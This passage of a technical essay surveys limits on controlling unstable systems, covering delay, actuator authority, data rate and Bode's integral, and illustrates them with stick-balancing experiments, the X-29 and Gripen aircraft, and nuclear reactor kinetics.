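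Controllers whose settings change over time can exceed the bound even when the delay is unknown. In *Use of time-varying control to achieve an arbitrarily large delay margin* (2002), Miller and Davison proved that a linear time-varying controller can have as large a delay margin as the designer wants. Their 2005 paper, *Stabilization in the Presence of an Uncertain Arbitrarily Large Delay*, mentions slow communications links and variable computing times as sources of such delays. Ringh and colleagues report that time-varying controllers can also achieve any chosen combination of gain and delay margins. In *Delay-Adaptive Full-State Predictor Feedback for Systems With Unknown Long Actuator Delay*, Krstic and Bresch-Pietri combine a predictor with a running estimate of the delay. Their controller stabilizes the plant from any starting state, even if the first estimate of the delay is far from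 the true value.

Some results on long delays don't apply to plants like the example. In *A Truncated Prediction Approach to Stabilization of Linear Systems*, Zhou, Lin and Duan simplify the predictor by dropping the part that depends on past pushes. They assume the plant is not exponentially unstable, so that a very low gain can control it. A plant with p = 6 needs a gain above 6, so this method won't work for it.

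### Limited effort

Every actuator has a strongest push, U, which engineers call its control authority. If x is greater than U/p, the growth term px is greater than U, and the deviation increases even if the controller pushes back with full force. It can only recover deviations smaller than U/p. Raising the gain doesn't help, because the controller then merely reaches full force sooner. With a reaction delay, the deviation grows by a factor of e^(pτ) before the push takes effect, so the deviation at the start has to satisfy

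|x(0)| < (U/p)e^(-pτ)

In the example, the delay shrinks the recoverable region to 30 percent of its size.

For a stick on a palm, U/p is the hand's greatest acceleration divided by g. If the hand can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and reacts instantly, it can save a stick of any length that starts at rest with a lean of less than 12 degrees. A reaction delay of 0.2 seconds makes shorter sticks harder to save, reducing the limit to 8 degrees for a ten-foot stick and to 3.5 degrees for a 27-centimetre stick (p = 6).

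One of Stein's basic facts about unstable plants is that a feedback loop around one is only locally stable. The plant returns to its desired state after a small deviation but not after a large enough one. His argument also applies to larger systems, because motion along an unstable mode obeys the same equation, and it applies to actuators that can move only at a limited speed. If the push starts from zero and can change at a rate of at most R, the recoverable deviation is R/p², so doubling p cuts it to a quarter.

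Stein simulated the X-29's controls with such a rate limit. Small commands produced the expected response, though with about 100 percent overshoot. Larger commands drove the control surfaces at their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than those made the simulated aircraft diverge. A designer therefore can't tell from the response to small commands how close the loop is to failure. Stein concluded that designers must restrict the operator's commands and check that the worst disturbances can't push the plant out of the recoverable region.

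A steady disturbance of size d in the direction of the deviation uses up part of the control authority and reduces the recoverable region to (U - d)/p. *Limitations for SISO systems* gives an example with p = 1, in which the disturbances are mild enough that a stable plant would need no control. Because the plant is unstable, the loop needs a bandwidth of at least 2 rad/s. Between 0.62 and 2 rad/s, countering the disturbances can take more force than the actuator has. Random disturbances with no maximum size, such as Gaussian noise, will eventually push the plant out of the recoverable region whatever the controller does.

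### Limited information

Suppose that a sensor sends the controller R bits per second over an error-free channel, and that the controller's information narrows the deviation down to an interval of width W. Over a time t, instability stretches the interval to We^(pt). The controller's pushes shift the interval but don't narrow it. In the same time the sensor can send Rt bits, which are enough to pick out one of 2^(Rt) equal parts. The remaining uncertainty is

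We^(pt) / 2^(Rt)

It shrinks only if

R > p / ln 2

The minimum for the example is 8.7 bits per second. The deviation doubles in a time of (ln 2)/p, which doubles the uncertainty, and one bit halves it. The channel therefore has to carry more than one bit per doubling time. If the plant has several unstable modes, the data rate R must exceed the sum of Re(p_i)/ln 2 over those modes.

Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of this data-rate theorem in the early 2000s. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2007) describes Nair and Evans's result as a tight lower bound for discrete-time plants. Tight means that at any rate above the minimum, some scheme for encoding the measurements works. No scheme works below the minimum, because the sensor can't send enough different messages to distinguish the possible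 states.

The minimum rate is small by the standards of digital equipment, but a loop that barely meets it performs poorly. Suppose disturbances add an uncertainty w during each doubling time and the sensor then sends b bits. The uncertainty just before each message settles at w/(1 - 2^(1-b)), which is 15w for an average of 1.1 bits per doubling time, 2w for 2 bits and 1.3w for 3 bits. More bits can't bring it below w, because each message carries no information about the disturbances that arrive after it. A fixed delay doesn't change the minimum rate, but it multiplies the remaining error by e^(pτ).

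A noisy analogue channel has a similar minimum. For the plant x' = px + u with white noise on the measurement link, a linear loop needs a signal power of at least 2p times the noise density to be stable. By Shannon's formula, a channel with that power and unlimited bandwidth has a capacity of exactly p/ln 2 bits per second.

Martins and Dahleh linked the data rate to Bode's integral. The channel has to carry p/ln 2 bits per second just to stabilize the plant, and only the remaining capacity can serve to reduce disturbances. If the capacity is C bits per second, then the area of ln|S| below zero, where the loop reduces disturbances, is at most

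π(C ln 2 - p)

Suppose the channel in the example carries 20 bits per second. Stabilization takes 8.7 of them, and the remaining 11.3 allow an area of about 25, which the loop can use to cut disturbances to a tenth of their size at frequencies up to 10.7 rad/s at most. Bode's integral alone sets no such maximum.

### Limits on any controller

A causal controller acts only on information it already has. Every physical controller is causal, including those that are nonlinear, change their settings or learn. Some of the limits apply only to linear controllers with fixed settings, while others apply to every causal controller.

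| Limit | With p = 6 per second and τ = 0.2 s | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| pτ < 1 | pτ = 1.2, so control fails | Proportional feedback |
| Delay margin of at most 2/p | 0.33 s | Linear controllers with fixed settings |
| Peak of \|T\| of at least e^(pτ) | 3.3 | Linear controllers with fixed settings |
| Measurement error ε leads to a deviation of at least εe^(pτ) | 3.3ε | Any causal controller |
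| Recoverable deviation below (U/p)e^(-pτ) | 0.05U | Any causal controller |
| Data rate above p/ln 2 | 8.7 bits per second | Any causal controller |

The peak of T has no direct meaning outside linear loops, but measurement errors have a similar effect under any causal controller. Suppose a sensor accurate to within ε reads zero. The true deviation could be +ε or -ε. The controller has the same information in either case, so it applies the same push, and during the delay the gap between the two possible deviations grows from 2ε to 2εe^(pτ). At least one of them must then be εe^(pτ) or larger in magnitude. Lowering this bound requires a more accurate sensor, a shorter delay or a slower plant.

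Bode's integral is also about S, which only linear loops have. Iglesias and co-authors extended it to nonlinear loops using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is. A signal's entropy rate is the unpredictability that each new value adds, given all the earlier ones. In a linear loop driven by random noise, the average of ln|S| over frequency equals the entropy rate of the output minus that of the disturbance. Signals in a nonlinear loop also have entropy rates, so this difference can replace the average of ln|S| there.

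A controller can't make the output more predictable than the disturbance. Each new output value is a fresh disturbance plus an amount already determined by the past, and adding that amount shifts the range of possible outcomes without narrowing it. An unstable plant makes the output even less predictable, because it keeps magnifying details of its starting state that were too small to measure before. These details appear at p/ln 2 bits per second, and the controller has to receive them to counter them. This is why the same sum over unstable modes sets both the minimum data rate and the total in Bode's integral.

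Iglesias derived a version of Bode's integral for linear time-varying loops, with long-run growth rates replacing the unstable poles. King's *Uncertainty Principle in Control Theory, Part I* (2014) also notes that the integral has a time-varying form. Iglesias and Zang derived a version for nonlinear loops, and Seron and colleagues also extend the waterbed effect to such loops. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang, 2022) traces the entropy approach through later work on noisy channels. Its own theorems concern linear loops with infinitely many unstable poles, where the integral keeps its usual form under certain convergence conditions.

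The entropy argument constrains only the average unpredictability of the output, so a nonlinear controller may still respond much better to one kind of event than to another. But if the disturbance is steady Gaussian noise, no controller can bring the output's average logarithmic amplification over frequency below the total for a linear loop. This is because Gaussian signals have the highest entropy rate among signals with the same strength at each frequency.

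### Buffering inside the plant

All of these limits take the plant as given, and changing the plant can relax them. Hancock and Ang (2018), in *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems*, study how living cells use feedback and buffering to keep the concentrations of important molecules steady. A buffer is a reserve that absorbs a molecule when there is too much of it and releases it when there is too little. Muscle cells hold a reserve of creatine phosphate that buffers ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy. The reserve fills and empties through ordinary chemical reactions, so the cell doesn't have to detect a shortage and adjust production.

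Hancock and Ang show that a buffer lowers Bode's integral:

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p_i) - (π/2)σ

Here σ is the rate at which excess molecules pass into the buffer, per unit of excess. The last term is the correction that a feedback loop loses with any delay. A buffer keeps this term because it acts alongside the loop and doesn't share its delay. With p = 6, a buffer with σ = 12 per second lowers the integral from 18.8 to zero.

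Buffering also reduces the penalty for wrong-way zeros. Hancock and Ang apply this to glycolysis, in which cells make ATP from sugar without oxygen. Glycolysis must use some ATP before it produces more, which gives its feedback loop both unstable poles and wrong-way zeros. Buffering lowers the smallest possible peak of S by a factor that depends on how strongly the buffer responds at the zero. If the zero is slow, a lossless buffer must be very large to help much.

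A buffer that loses nothing can't stabilize a plant by itself, because it resists changes but has no effect on a constant excess. A buffer that drains can also correct a constant excess, but the cell may have to produce more to replace the losses, which can enlarge the disturbances and cancel part of the benefit.

Even a buffer without losses slows the instability. Suppose that the example plant gains a buffer that takes in excess at a rate of 12 per second and releases it at the same rate. If b is the amount in the buffer, then

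x' = 6x - 12x + 12b + u

b' = 12x - 12b

With u = 0, solutions of the form e^(st) must satisfy s² + 18s - 72 = 0, whose positive root is 3.4. The buffer lengthens the doubling time from 0.12 to 0.21 seconds and lowers pτ from 1.2 to 0.67. Proportional feedback couldn't stabilize the original plant with a delay of 0.2 seconds, but with the buffer it works at any gain between 6 and about 11.9.

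## Experiments on people controlling unstable systems

Researchers can test these limits on people by making an unstable system diverge faster, or by lengthening its delay, until they lose control. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak introduced one such test, the critical tracking task, in 1966. The operator tries to hold a display steady while the apparatus steadily increases its rate of divergence. The score is the rate of divergence when the operator loses control.

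The condition pτ < 1 converts this score into a delay. An operator who responds only to the display's position and loses control when p reaches 5 per second has an effective delay of about 0.2 seconds. But by the 2/p bound, an operator who also responds to the display's speed could in principle keep control at the same p with a delay of almost 0.4 seconds. The score therefore depends both on how long people take to respond and on how well they use what they see.

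### The critical task with people and monkeys

Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, ran a version of the task with 18 people and compared them with two rhesus monkeys from an earlier study. Each subject moved a hand from side to side to keep a cursor on a screen. If x is the cursor's position and h the hand's, the cursor obeys

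x' = λ(x + h)

where λ is the rate of the unstable mode, p in the notation used so far. The cursor stands still whenever the hand mirrors it exactly (h = -x), wherever on the screen it happens to be. In the basic version, subjects had to keep the cursor within 10 cm of the centre for six seconds. The experimenters held λ constant during each trial and raised it in steps between trials. They defined a subject's critical rate as the value of λ at which half the trials failed.

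In both species the success rate fell along an S-shaped curve as λ rose. The hand also lagged the cursor by less, mirrored it more closely and, in most subjects, moved less relative to it. Delayed proportional feedback would have to change in a similar way, because its range of workable gains shrinks to nothing as λτ approaches 1, and near that limit the hand can do little except mirror the cursor.

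The lag between cursor and hand, however, depends on the subjects' instructions as well as the nervous system's delay. Sadeghi and colleagues told six of the subjects to keep the cursor at the centre of the screen and another six to keep it still anywhere. The two groups succeeded about equally often, but the centring group had a clearly longer lag and made larger hand movements. A delay measured on an easy version of a task can therefore overstate the delay that matters at the point of failure.

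A six-second trial is also a lenient test of stability. A cursor that starts 1 mm from the centre and drifts away at a net rate of 0.7 per second is still on the screen when the trial ends, so a subject can pass even if the loop is slightly unstable. But random errors can push the cursor off the screen even when the loop is stable on average. The critical rate is close to the edge of stability but may not be exactly at it.

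### The shortest stick a novice can balance

Stick balancing gives a sharper comparison with theory, because the length of the stick sets p. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, considered a controller that responds to the lean of a uniform stick and to the speed of the lean, both τ seconds late. As the stick gets shorter, the range of workable settings shrinks, and it vanishes at a length of

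L = (3/4)gτ²

At that length pτ is √2, or about 1.41. This limit is looser than pτ < 1 because the controller can choose separately how strongly to respond to lean and to speed.

Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 people in a single day. Each person used a computer mouse to move the base of a simulated stick, which appeared 23 cm tall on the screen whatever its simulated length. The screen, the filtering of the mouse signal and the refresh rate added 122 milliseconds of delay. The experimenters added up to 300 milliseconds more in steps of 50, and at each delay they searched for the shortest stick the person could balance. A person succeeded at a given length if they kept the stick within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

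They also measured each person's delay in three ways. Pressing a button when a light flashed took 227 milliseconds on average, and choosing between two buttons took 258. In the third test, the stick vanished from the screen for half a second during a balancing trial, and the first large correction came about 270 milliseconds after it reappeared. Some people moved before the stick reappeared, although the experimenters had told them not to. Kovacs and colleagues attributed these early movements to an internal prediction of where the stick would be.

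The shortest stick people could manage grew roughly with the square of the total delay, so doubling the delay made it about four times as long. The square law fitted well for 21 of the 27 people, with R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) above 0.85. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that the product pτ determines when people fail, because the experimenters changed τ directly and p at the limit changed in inverse proportion.

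Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula gives. Kovacs and colleagues attributed the gap to errors in how people perceive the stick and carry out their corrections. If a person's response to the lean is off by 10 percent, the shortest stick that plain delayed feedback is guaranteed to balance is 2.4 times as long. In the model, errors in the response to lean alone would have to be between 3 and 28 percent to explain each person's results, with an average of 14 percent. Errors in the response to speed alone would have to average 40 percent. That figure is higher because of the shape of the model's stable region, and is not separate evidence that people judge speed badly.

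These percentages are upper limits on a kind of error that the experimenters did not observe directly. Noise, lapses of attention or a poor choice of response could produce the same gap. With the shortest sticks and no added delay, the largest lean averaged only 0.97 degrees, although the test allowed 20. The screen could show far smaller changes, so its resolution did not limit people.

### Practised balancers and the formula

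Practised balancers can balance shorter sticks than the formula allows. In *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (2016), Milton, Meyer and colleagues studied seated experts who balanced real sticks on a fingertip. For the experts' delay of 0.23 seconds, the formula gives a minimum stick length of 39 cm, but the shortest stick they could balance for 240 seconds was 32 cm.

| Controller | Total delay | Shortest stick | pτ at the limit |
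|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delayed feedback without errors | any | (3/4)gτ² | 1.41 |
| Novice with a 28% error | 0.39 s | 5.1 m | 0.67 |
| Novice with a 14% error | 0.39 s | 3.2 m | 0.85 |
| Novice with a 3% error | 0.39 s | 1.8 m | 1.12 |
| Experts with a real stick | 0.23 s | 0.32 m | 1.56 |

The stick lengths in the novice rows are calculated from the errors Kovacs and colleagues estimated, using their model and the average delay. The experts' shorter delay explains only part of the difference. A delay of 0.23 seconds instead of 0.39 reduces the shortest stick's length by a factor of 2.9, but the typical novice's shortest stick is ten times as long as the experts'. The rest could come from practice, the feel of a real stick on the finger, or the awkwardness of a mouse. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

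Practice alone is slow to help. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* summarises an earlier experiment in which six people aged 8 to 52 tried to balance sticks of 39 and 62 cm. After two hours of training, three of them could not keep a stick up for 20 seconds, and the experimenters excluded them. The other three practised for 14 hours over ten days and improved. Their hand speed changed mostly in small steps, but occasionally in very large ones.

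Some of the improvement may come from a shorter delay, which Leong and Doyle say is typical of trained people. Some comes from better settings. In *Establishing metrics and control laws for the learning process*, Bencsik, Buza and colleagues found that people learning to balance a ball on a beam moved towards settings that reduce overshoot and make the ball settle sooner. Experts at balancing a stick seem to aim instead for less movement and force at the fingertip. In simulations by Milton and colleagues, their responses were close to the edge of stability, where less of both is needed.

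### Where the eyes look

A person can also drop the stick by looking too low on it. Leong and Doyle treat the point on which the eyes fix as the control loop's measurement. If that point is at least two-thirds of the way up a uniform stick, its position adds no difficulty. If it is lower, the stick can swing while that point stays still. The system then has a right-half-plane zero, which makes balancing harder and gets slower as the gaze drops.

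For a light stick 1.5 metres long and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the lowest possible peak of T, the amplification of measurement errors, is 2.6 when the person looks near the top. Looking a third of the way up raises this minimum to about 15. Halving the stick's length while still looking near the top raises it less, from 2.6 to 3.8.

The comparison assumes that the person sees only the point they are looking at. Normally they also see the rest of the stick in their peripheral vision, so Leong and Doyle suggest wearing a cap to block it. They report no measurements of their own, but they cite earlier experiments that agree on the effect of gaze.

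### Prediction and waiting

If the measured delay is the right one, the experts' value of 1.56 rules out the plain controller in the formula, but it does not rule out prediction. Insperger and Milton (2017) argue from the experts' performance that balancers predict. *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, a 2024 study of how to forecast falls, also models the person as a predictor.

*Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023), however, compared six people who had practised for many days with 25 who had practised for one. In simulations, delayed feedback without prediction matched the recorded movements better than a predictive controller did. This need not contradict the fingertip result, because the practised group used a 90 cm stick, which feedback without prediction can balance at any delay up to 0.35 seconds. People may predict only when the stick is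 too short to balance otherwise, although no one has yet tested the same people with sticks above and below that length.

People might instead cope with delay by acting only some of the time. A leaning stick has one motion that grows and one that dies away. If the stick is swinging back towards vertical at the right speed, the growing motion is absent and the stick rises by itself. A controller that keeps pushing in response to old information can disrupt this, so it may do better to stop pushing for a moment. In *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*, Yoshikawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) studied whether people use this strategy when balancing a pendulum on a hand-held cart.

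In *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing*, a 2013 experiment, people balanced a simulated pendulum with signals from their leg muscles. Most learned to act in bursts, but a third succeeded by correcting continuously. In the 2019 simulations of *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum*, an intermittent controller, which waits between corrections, matched the limit of human performance only after the researchers added a prediction about once a second.

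A third option is to stiffen the joint by tensing opposing muscles. Stiffness acts without delay, like the buffer in a cell, but *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task* (2020) notes that it takes a lot of energy and argues that intermittent control is the more natural solution.

None of these methods avoids the limits that apply to every causal controller. Milton and colleagues found that experts have a dead zone, a range of lean angles too small for them to perceive. With a 32 cm stick, once the error leaves the dead zone, it grows 4.8-fold during the 0.23-second delay, and prediction cannot remove this growth.

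The results therefore show the need for a better model of the operator but no change to the theory. The formula for the shortest stick assumes a controller with two fixed responses and no memory, which doesn't describe expert humans. But the experiments don't strongly confirm the causal limits either. To test those limits, researchers would need to independently measure each person's perceptual error and greatest useful push, along with the delay and the shortest stick the person can balance.

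Factors other than delay also affect how long a person can balance a stick. In *Balancing with Vibration*, Milton, Ohira and colleagues (2009) had people balance a stick on a fingertip while a platform shook the fingertip up and down by a millimetre, 15 to 50 times a second. The average balancing time roughly doubled. The vibration did not shorten the neural delay, but it made the tip of the stick wander less relative to the finger. Rapid shaking can hold a pendulum upright without any feedback, but by the standard formula this shaking was far too weak to do so. The benefit must therefore have come through the person's control, and a model with only p and τ would not predict it.

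### Speed and accuracy in layers

Nerves and muscles also have to trade speed against accuracy. The best-known measurement of this trade-off is Fitts's law, which comes from experiments in which people move a hand or a pointer to a target. Halving the target's width at the same distance requires one more bit of accuracy and lengthens the movement by a roughly fixed time. The data-rate condition requires this added time per bit to be shorter than the doubling time of an unstable plant.

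Yorie Nakahira, John Doyle and their co-workers argue that people perform well despite this trade-off because the body combines unlike parts. They call the result a diversity-enabled sweet spot. They develop the idea in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) and apply it to reaching in *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot* (2019). *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) uses the example of riding a bike, which seems to demand more speed and accuracy than nerves and muscles have. A fast, inaccurate layer and a slow, accurate one can manage it together if the architecture gives each the work that suits it.

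Leong and Doyle describe a demonstration that anyone can repeat by looking at one hand while shaking either the hand or the head and keeping the other still. The hand blurs when it shakes, but looks much sharper when the head shakes at the same rate. The same eye muscles are used both times, but they depend on slow visual tracking when the hand moves and on a reflex that senses head movement with very little delay when the head moves. A person's available bandwidth therefore depends on which layer makes the correction.

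A fast layer helps compensate for a slow layer's delay only if it can sense the growing deviation. Otherwise, the slow layer must control the deviation alone. The eye reflex, for example, responds to head movements, so it does not help when only the hand moves.

### From one person to an organisation

In all these experiments, one person controls one physical mode that diverges within seconds. The conditions depend only on the product pτ, so the short time scale alone does not make the results irrelevant to slower systems. A deviation that doubles every week and takes a week to correct has the same pτ as one that doubles every second and takes a second to correct. The square law in the virtual-stick experiment supports this scaling for human controllers, but only for delays between about 0.4 and 0.7 seconds.

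The numbers for margins do not transfer in the same way. A typical novice failed at a pτ of about 0.85 because of particular errors in seeing a stick and moving a mouse. An organisation that corrects something over weeks makes different errors, and its delay is the time it takes to notice, decide and act, each of which can vary from case to case. Its members may also disagree about the desired state, whereas everyone balancing a stick knows it should be upright. No experiment of this kind measures how these differences change the value of pτ at which control fails.

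The subjects were also allowed to fail. They dropped sticks for hours while they learned, and in the virtual task a length counted as manageable after one success in five attempts. If a single failure were unacceptable, the same people would have needed longer sticks, and the limits in the table would be too optimistic.

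## Records from aircraft and reactors

A person who drops a stick can try again, but control of an aircraft or a reactor can usually fail only once. Grumman's X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, is the best-documented aircraft in this literature. Its two prototypes made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Stein, whose employer Honeywell supplied the control hardware and software, used the X-29 to show what Bode's integral means for a real machine.

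### The X-29 as Stein told it

Grumman made the X-29 unstable on purpose. An aircraft is unstable if its centre of pressure, the point where lift acts, is ahead of its centre of gravity. A small nose-up movement then increases the lift, which pushes the nose up further. Designers of stable aircraft put the centre of pressure behind the centre of gravity and add a tail that pushes down to keep the nose level. The tail adds weight and cancels some of the lift, so a less stable aircraft is more efficient.

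The X-29's designers wanted it to be only slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. But an aircraft's centre of pressure moves forward when it slows below the speed of sound, and at subsonic speeds the X-29's unstable mode reached p = 6 rad/s, close to that of a one-foot stick balanced upright.

Stein estimated the frequency up to which each part of the control loop was reliable. He put the sensors at 120 rad/s or more, the airflow around the control surfaces at about 100 and the actuators at about 70. The flight computers, which updated 80 times a second, were reliable up to 30 or 40 rad/s, and the fuselage began to bend at about 40. He therefore took 40 rad/s as the available bandwidth Ωa, or 6.7 times p. For good performance up to Ω1 = 3 rad/s, his formula gives a lowest possible peak sensitivity, Ms, of about 1.75. The largest phase margin he could get from a realizable loop of this shape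 was 35 degrees, short of the 45 required by the military specification.

By the same formula, guaranteeing 45 degrees at p = 6 requires an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what Stein thought the aircraft's hardware had. Giving up all performance beyond bare stability would lower that only to about 71 rad/s.

Several design teams worked on the problem without knowing this. They used optimization software from the start and argued for years over what the others were doing wrong. None of them found a controller that met the specification, and the aircraft needed an exemption to fly. The loop's response that engineers measured in flight was close to the one Stein had derived from the integral.

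However, Stein already knew how the design work had ended when he made his calculation, so its value as a forecast depends on whether an engineer could have arrived at 40 rad/s beforehand.

### NASA's second look

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer used NASA's detailed models of the X-29 and found that Stein's figure of 40 rad/s was reasonable but the reasons he gave for it were wrong. The first structural bending modes started at about 70 rad/s. The computer ran at 80 cycles a second but alternated between pitch and the sideways motions, so each control law ran at 40 cycles a second. That rate has a Nyquist frequency of 126 rad/s, which Grauer considers sufficient.

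The main limit came from the actuators, whose response starts to fade at 20 rad/s, and the control law. Grauer shows this by building up one of the models in stages. With only the basic controller, the actuators and the airframe, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s. Adding the pitch-rate sensor and the filters that suppress structural vibration lowered it to about 16 rad/s. The designers' lead network, a filter that responds to how quickly a signal is changing and so makes up for some of the lag in the loop, then raised it to about 40 rad/s.

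Stein said that the hardware alone fixes the available bandwidth, Ωa. In Grauer's analysis it is partly a design choice, but Grauer fits Ωa to the shape of the sensitivity function S, whereas Stein meant the limit of what the designer can predict. A lead network can change the shape of S only at frequencies where the hardware is still predictable. Grauer's results agree with the theorem itself. His numerical value for Bode's integral equalled πp to four decimal places at all three stages of the build-up.

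Grauer's six models cover three flight conditions, each with the normal digital controls and with the simpler analogue backup. The table compares each model's peak with the lowest peak Stein's formula gives for the same p, using his values of 40 and 3 rad/s.

| Speed and controls | p (rad/s) | Lowest Ms by Stein's formula | Ms in the model | Phase margin in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, digital | 1.51 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 49° |
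| Mach 0.26, analogue | 1.52 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 46° |
| Mach 0.70, digital | 2.86 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45° |
| Mach 0.70, analogue | 3.05 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 39° |
| Mach 0.90, digital | 5.12 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 35° |
| Mach 0.90, analogue | 5.18 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 35° |

The peak rises with p, as the theory requires, and no model has a peak below the formula's minimum. But the formula predicts the actual peak poorly. At Mach 0.90 the peak was 2.7 with the digital controls and 2.0 with the other controller. Stein's phase margin of 35 degrees looks accurate partly because two errors cancel. The real peaks were higher than he calculated, which lowers the guaranteed minimum margin, but the real margins were well above that minimum. For the digital controls at Mach 0.90, the peak of 2.7 guarantees only 21 degrees.

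When Grauer fitted the formula to all six models together, the best value of Ωa was 21 rad/s, with bounds at 17 and 30. An engineer who had to choose a value before the control law existed would probably have used the actuators' 20 rad/s. At the X-29's design point, the formula then gives a peak of 3.0, which makes the aircraft look close to unflyable, whereas 40 rad/s makes it look marginal.

### The X-59 and faster airframes

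Grauer revisited the X-29 because of a newer aircraft, the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to fly faster than sound with a quieter sonic boom. The X-59's designers also had trouble meeting the standard military margins in parts of the flight envelope, and they worked out lower requirements suited to its mission.

The X-59's unstable mode has p of about 3.1 rad/s at worst, half that of the X-29. The X-59 is still not much easier to control, because its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 rad/s, also roughly half the X-29's figure. These vibrations are so close in frequency to the range the controller needs that the designers could not add phase lead as they had on the X-29.

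The X-59 uses the same actuator as the X-29, so an engineer might assume an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. For the most unstable condition, Stein's formula then gives a lowest peak between 1.5 and 2.2, depending on how much performance the designer wants. Grauer compared this with 203 linear models of the aircraft at different speeds and altitudes. The best-fitting curve gives a peak of about 2.7, so the estimate from hardware was too optimistic. Fitting S at a single flight condition worked no better. At the design point, one method gave an available bandwidth of 16 rad/s and another gave 31 rad/s.

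The peaks made the aircraft look worse than it was. The gain and phase margins Grauer calculated directly from the models were acceptable, although they were not measured in flight. He concludes that Stein's method helps explain why a design is difficult but is too imprecise to set design limits. He recommends using the usual detailed models and simulations to set them.

Better hardware can make a faster instability manageable. *What's New is What's Old*, by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, compares simplified models of missile-like airframes with actuators that respond up to about 126 rad/s. It rates an airframe with p = 7.3 rad/s as acceptable, although that airframe diverges faster than the X-29 did. Its peak sensitivity is 2.34, and the loop gain can fall by about 70 percent before the controlled system becomes unstable. An airframe with p = 12.9 rad/s is rated unacceptable, because its peak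 sensitivity is 2.88 and a fall of about 40 percent in loop gain makes the system unstable. Often the only remedy is to improve the plant or its equipment, for example with faster actuators, higher sampling rates or tighter control of the centre of gravity.

### Large commands and the Gripen

An actuator's bandwidth also depends on how far it has to move, because the frequency multiplied by the size of the swing can't exceed the actuator's maximum rate. A control surface that can turn at up to 60 degrees per second can swing 2 degrees each way at up to 30 rad/s, but 10 degrees each way at only 6 rad/s. A loop that is fast enough for small corrections can therefore be too slow for large ones, and the lag grows with the size of the swing.

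Stein used this to explain the loss of a prototype JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that crashed while landing on 2 February 1989. The aircraft was unstable, though it diverged about half as fast as the X-29. Press reports at the time suggested that the control hardware had worked but the control law had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum rate. In notes added in 2003, Stein wrote that investigators had indeed attributed the accident to oscillations involving actuator limits.

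The remedy he described was to redesign the control law for a lower available bandwidth, which by Bode's integral means accepting poorer performance. The first redesign was not enough, and a second aircraft crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

### Controllers that must not fail

A stable plant drifts or settles if its controller stops working. On the X-29, with p = 6, any deviation at the moment the controller stopped would grow 400-fold in one second. In Stein's words, if such a controller fails, "you eject or you die," and engineers call it flight-critical.

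Ordinary electronics are not nearly reliable enough for this. Stein put the failure rate of even the best equipment at between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand per operating hour. Designers therefore install several copies, called channels, and use the output that the majority agree on. Keeping a working majority after f failures requires 2f + 1 channels, so tolerating one failure requires three. If each channel has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that two of the three fail in the same hour is about three in a million.

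Voting is hard because the channels read different sensors, so their outputs never agree exactly, and the designer has to decide how much disagreement counts as a failure. Many control laws also add up past errors, so small differences in sensor noise accumulate and healthy channels drift apart until their disagreement exceeds any threshold. Engineers can prevent this by making the channels share their data and run in step, but the links between the channels must then be at least as reliable as the channels themselves.

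Adding identical channels does not protect against a mistake in their shared design, because every channel makes the same error at the same time. Stein called such a mistake a generic fault. The usual defence is to build some channels differently. The X-29 had three digital channels and three analogue backups with simpler control laws. The Airbus A320, a stable airliner that still depends on its computers during landing, used two brands of microprocessor and software from separate teams.

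### Why reactors normally diverge slowly

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction in which each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. If each generation of neutrons is larger than the last, the power grows exponentially. Engineers measure this growth by the reactivity ρ, the fraction by which the neutron population would grow from one generation to the next, so the power is steady when ρ = 0.

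In a graphite reactor, a generation of neutrons lasts about a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons appeared at the moment of fission, a reactivity of only 0.00065 would double the power about once a second. Motor-driven control rods would have difficulty keeping up.

Reactors are manageable because a small share of their neutrons arrive late. In uranium-235, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come from fission products that take from a fraction of a second to more than a minute to decay. The share of these delayed neutrons is written β. As long as the reactivity ρ is smaller than β, the prompt neutrons, those released at once, can't sustain the reaction alone, so the power can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive.

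A standard simplified model shows the effect. Let n be the number of neutrons, C the number of fission products that have yet to release a delayed neutron, λ the rate at which these decay and Λ the generation time. Then

n' = ((ρ - β)/Λ)n + λC

C' = (β/Λ)n - λC

When ρ is below β, the first term in the equation for n is negative, so the prompt neutrons would die out without the supply from C. The values β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and Λ = 0.001 seconds give the following doubling times.

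| Reactivity ρ | Doubling time if all neutrons were prompt | Doubling time with delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1β | 1.1 s | 79 s |
| 0.5β | 0.21 s | 9.1 s |
| 0.9β | 0.12 s | 1.7 s |
| β | 0.11 s | 1.0 s |
| 1.5β | 0.07 s | 0.20 s |
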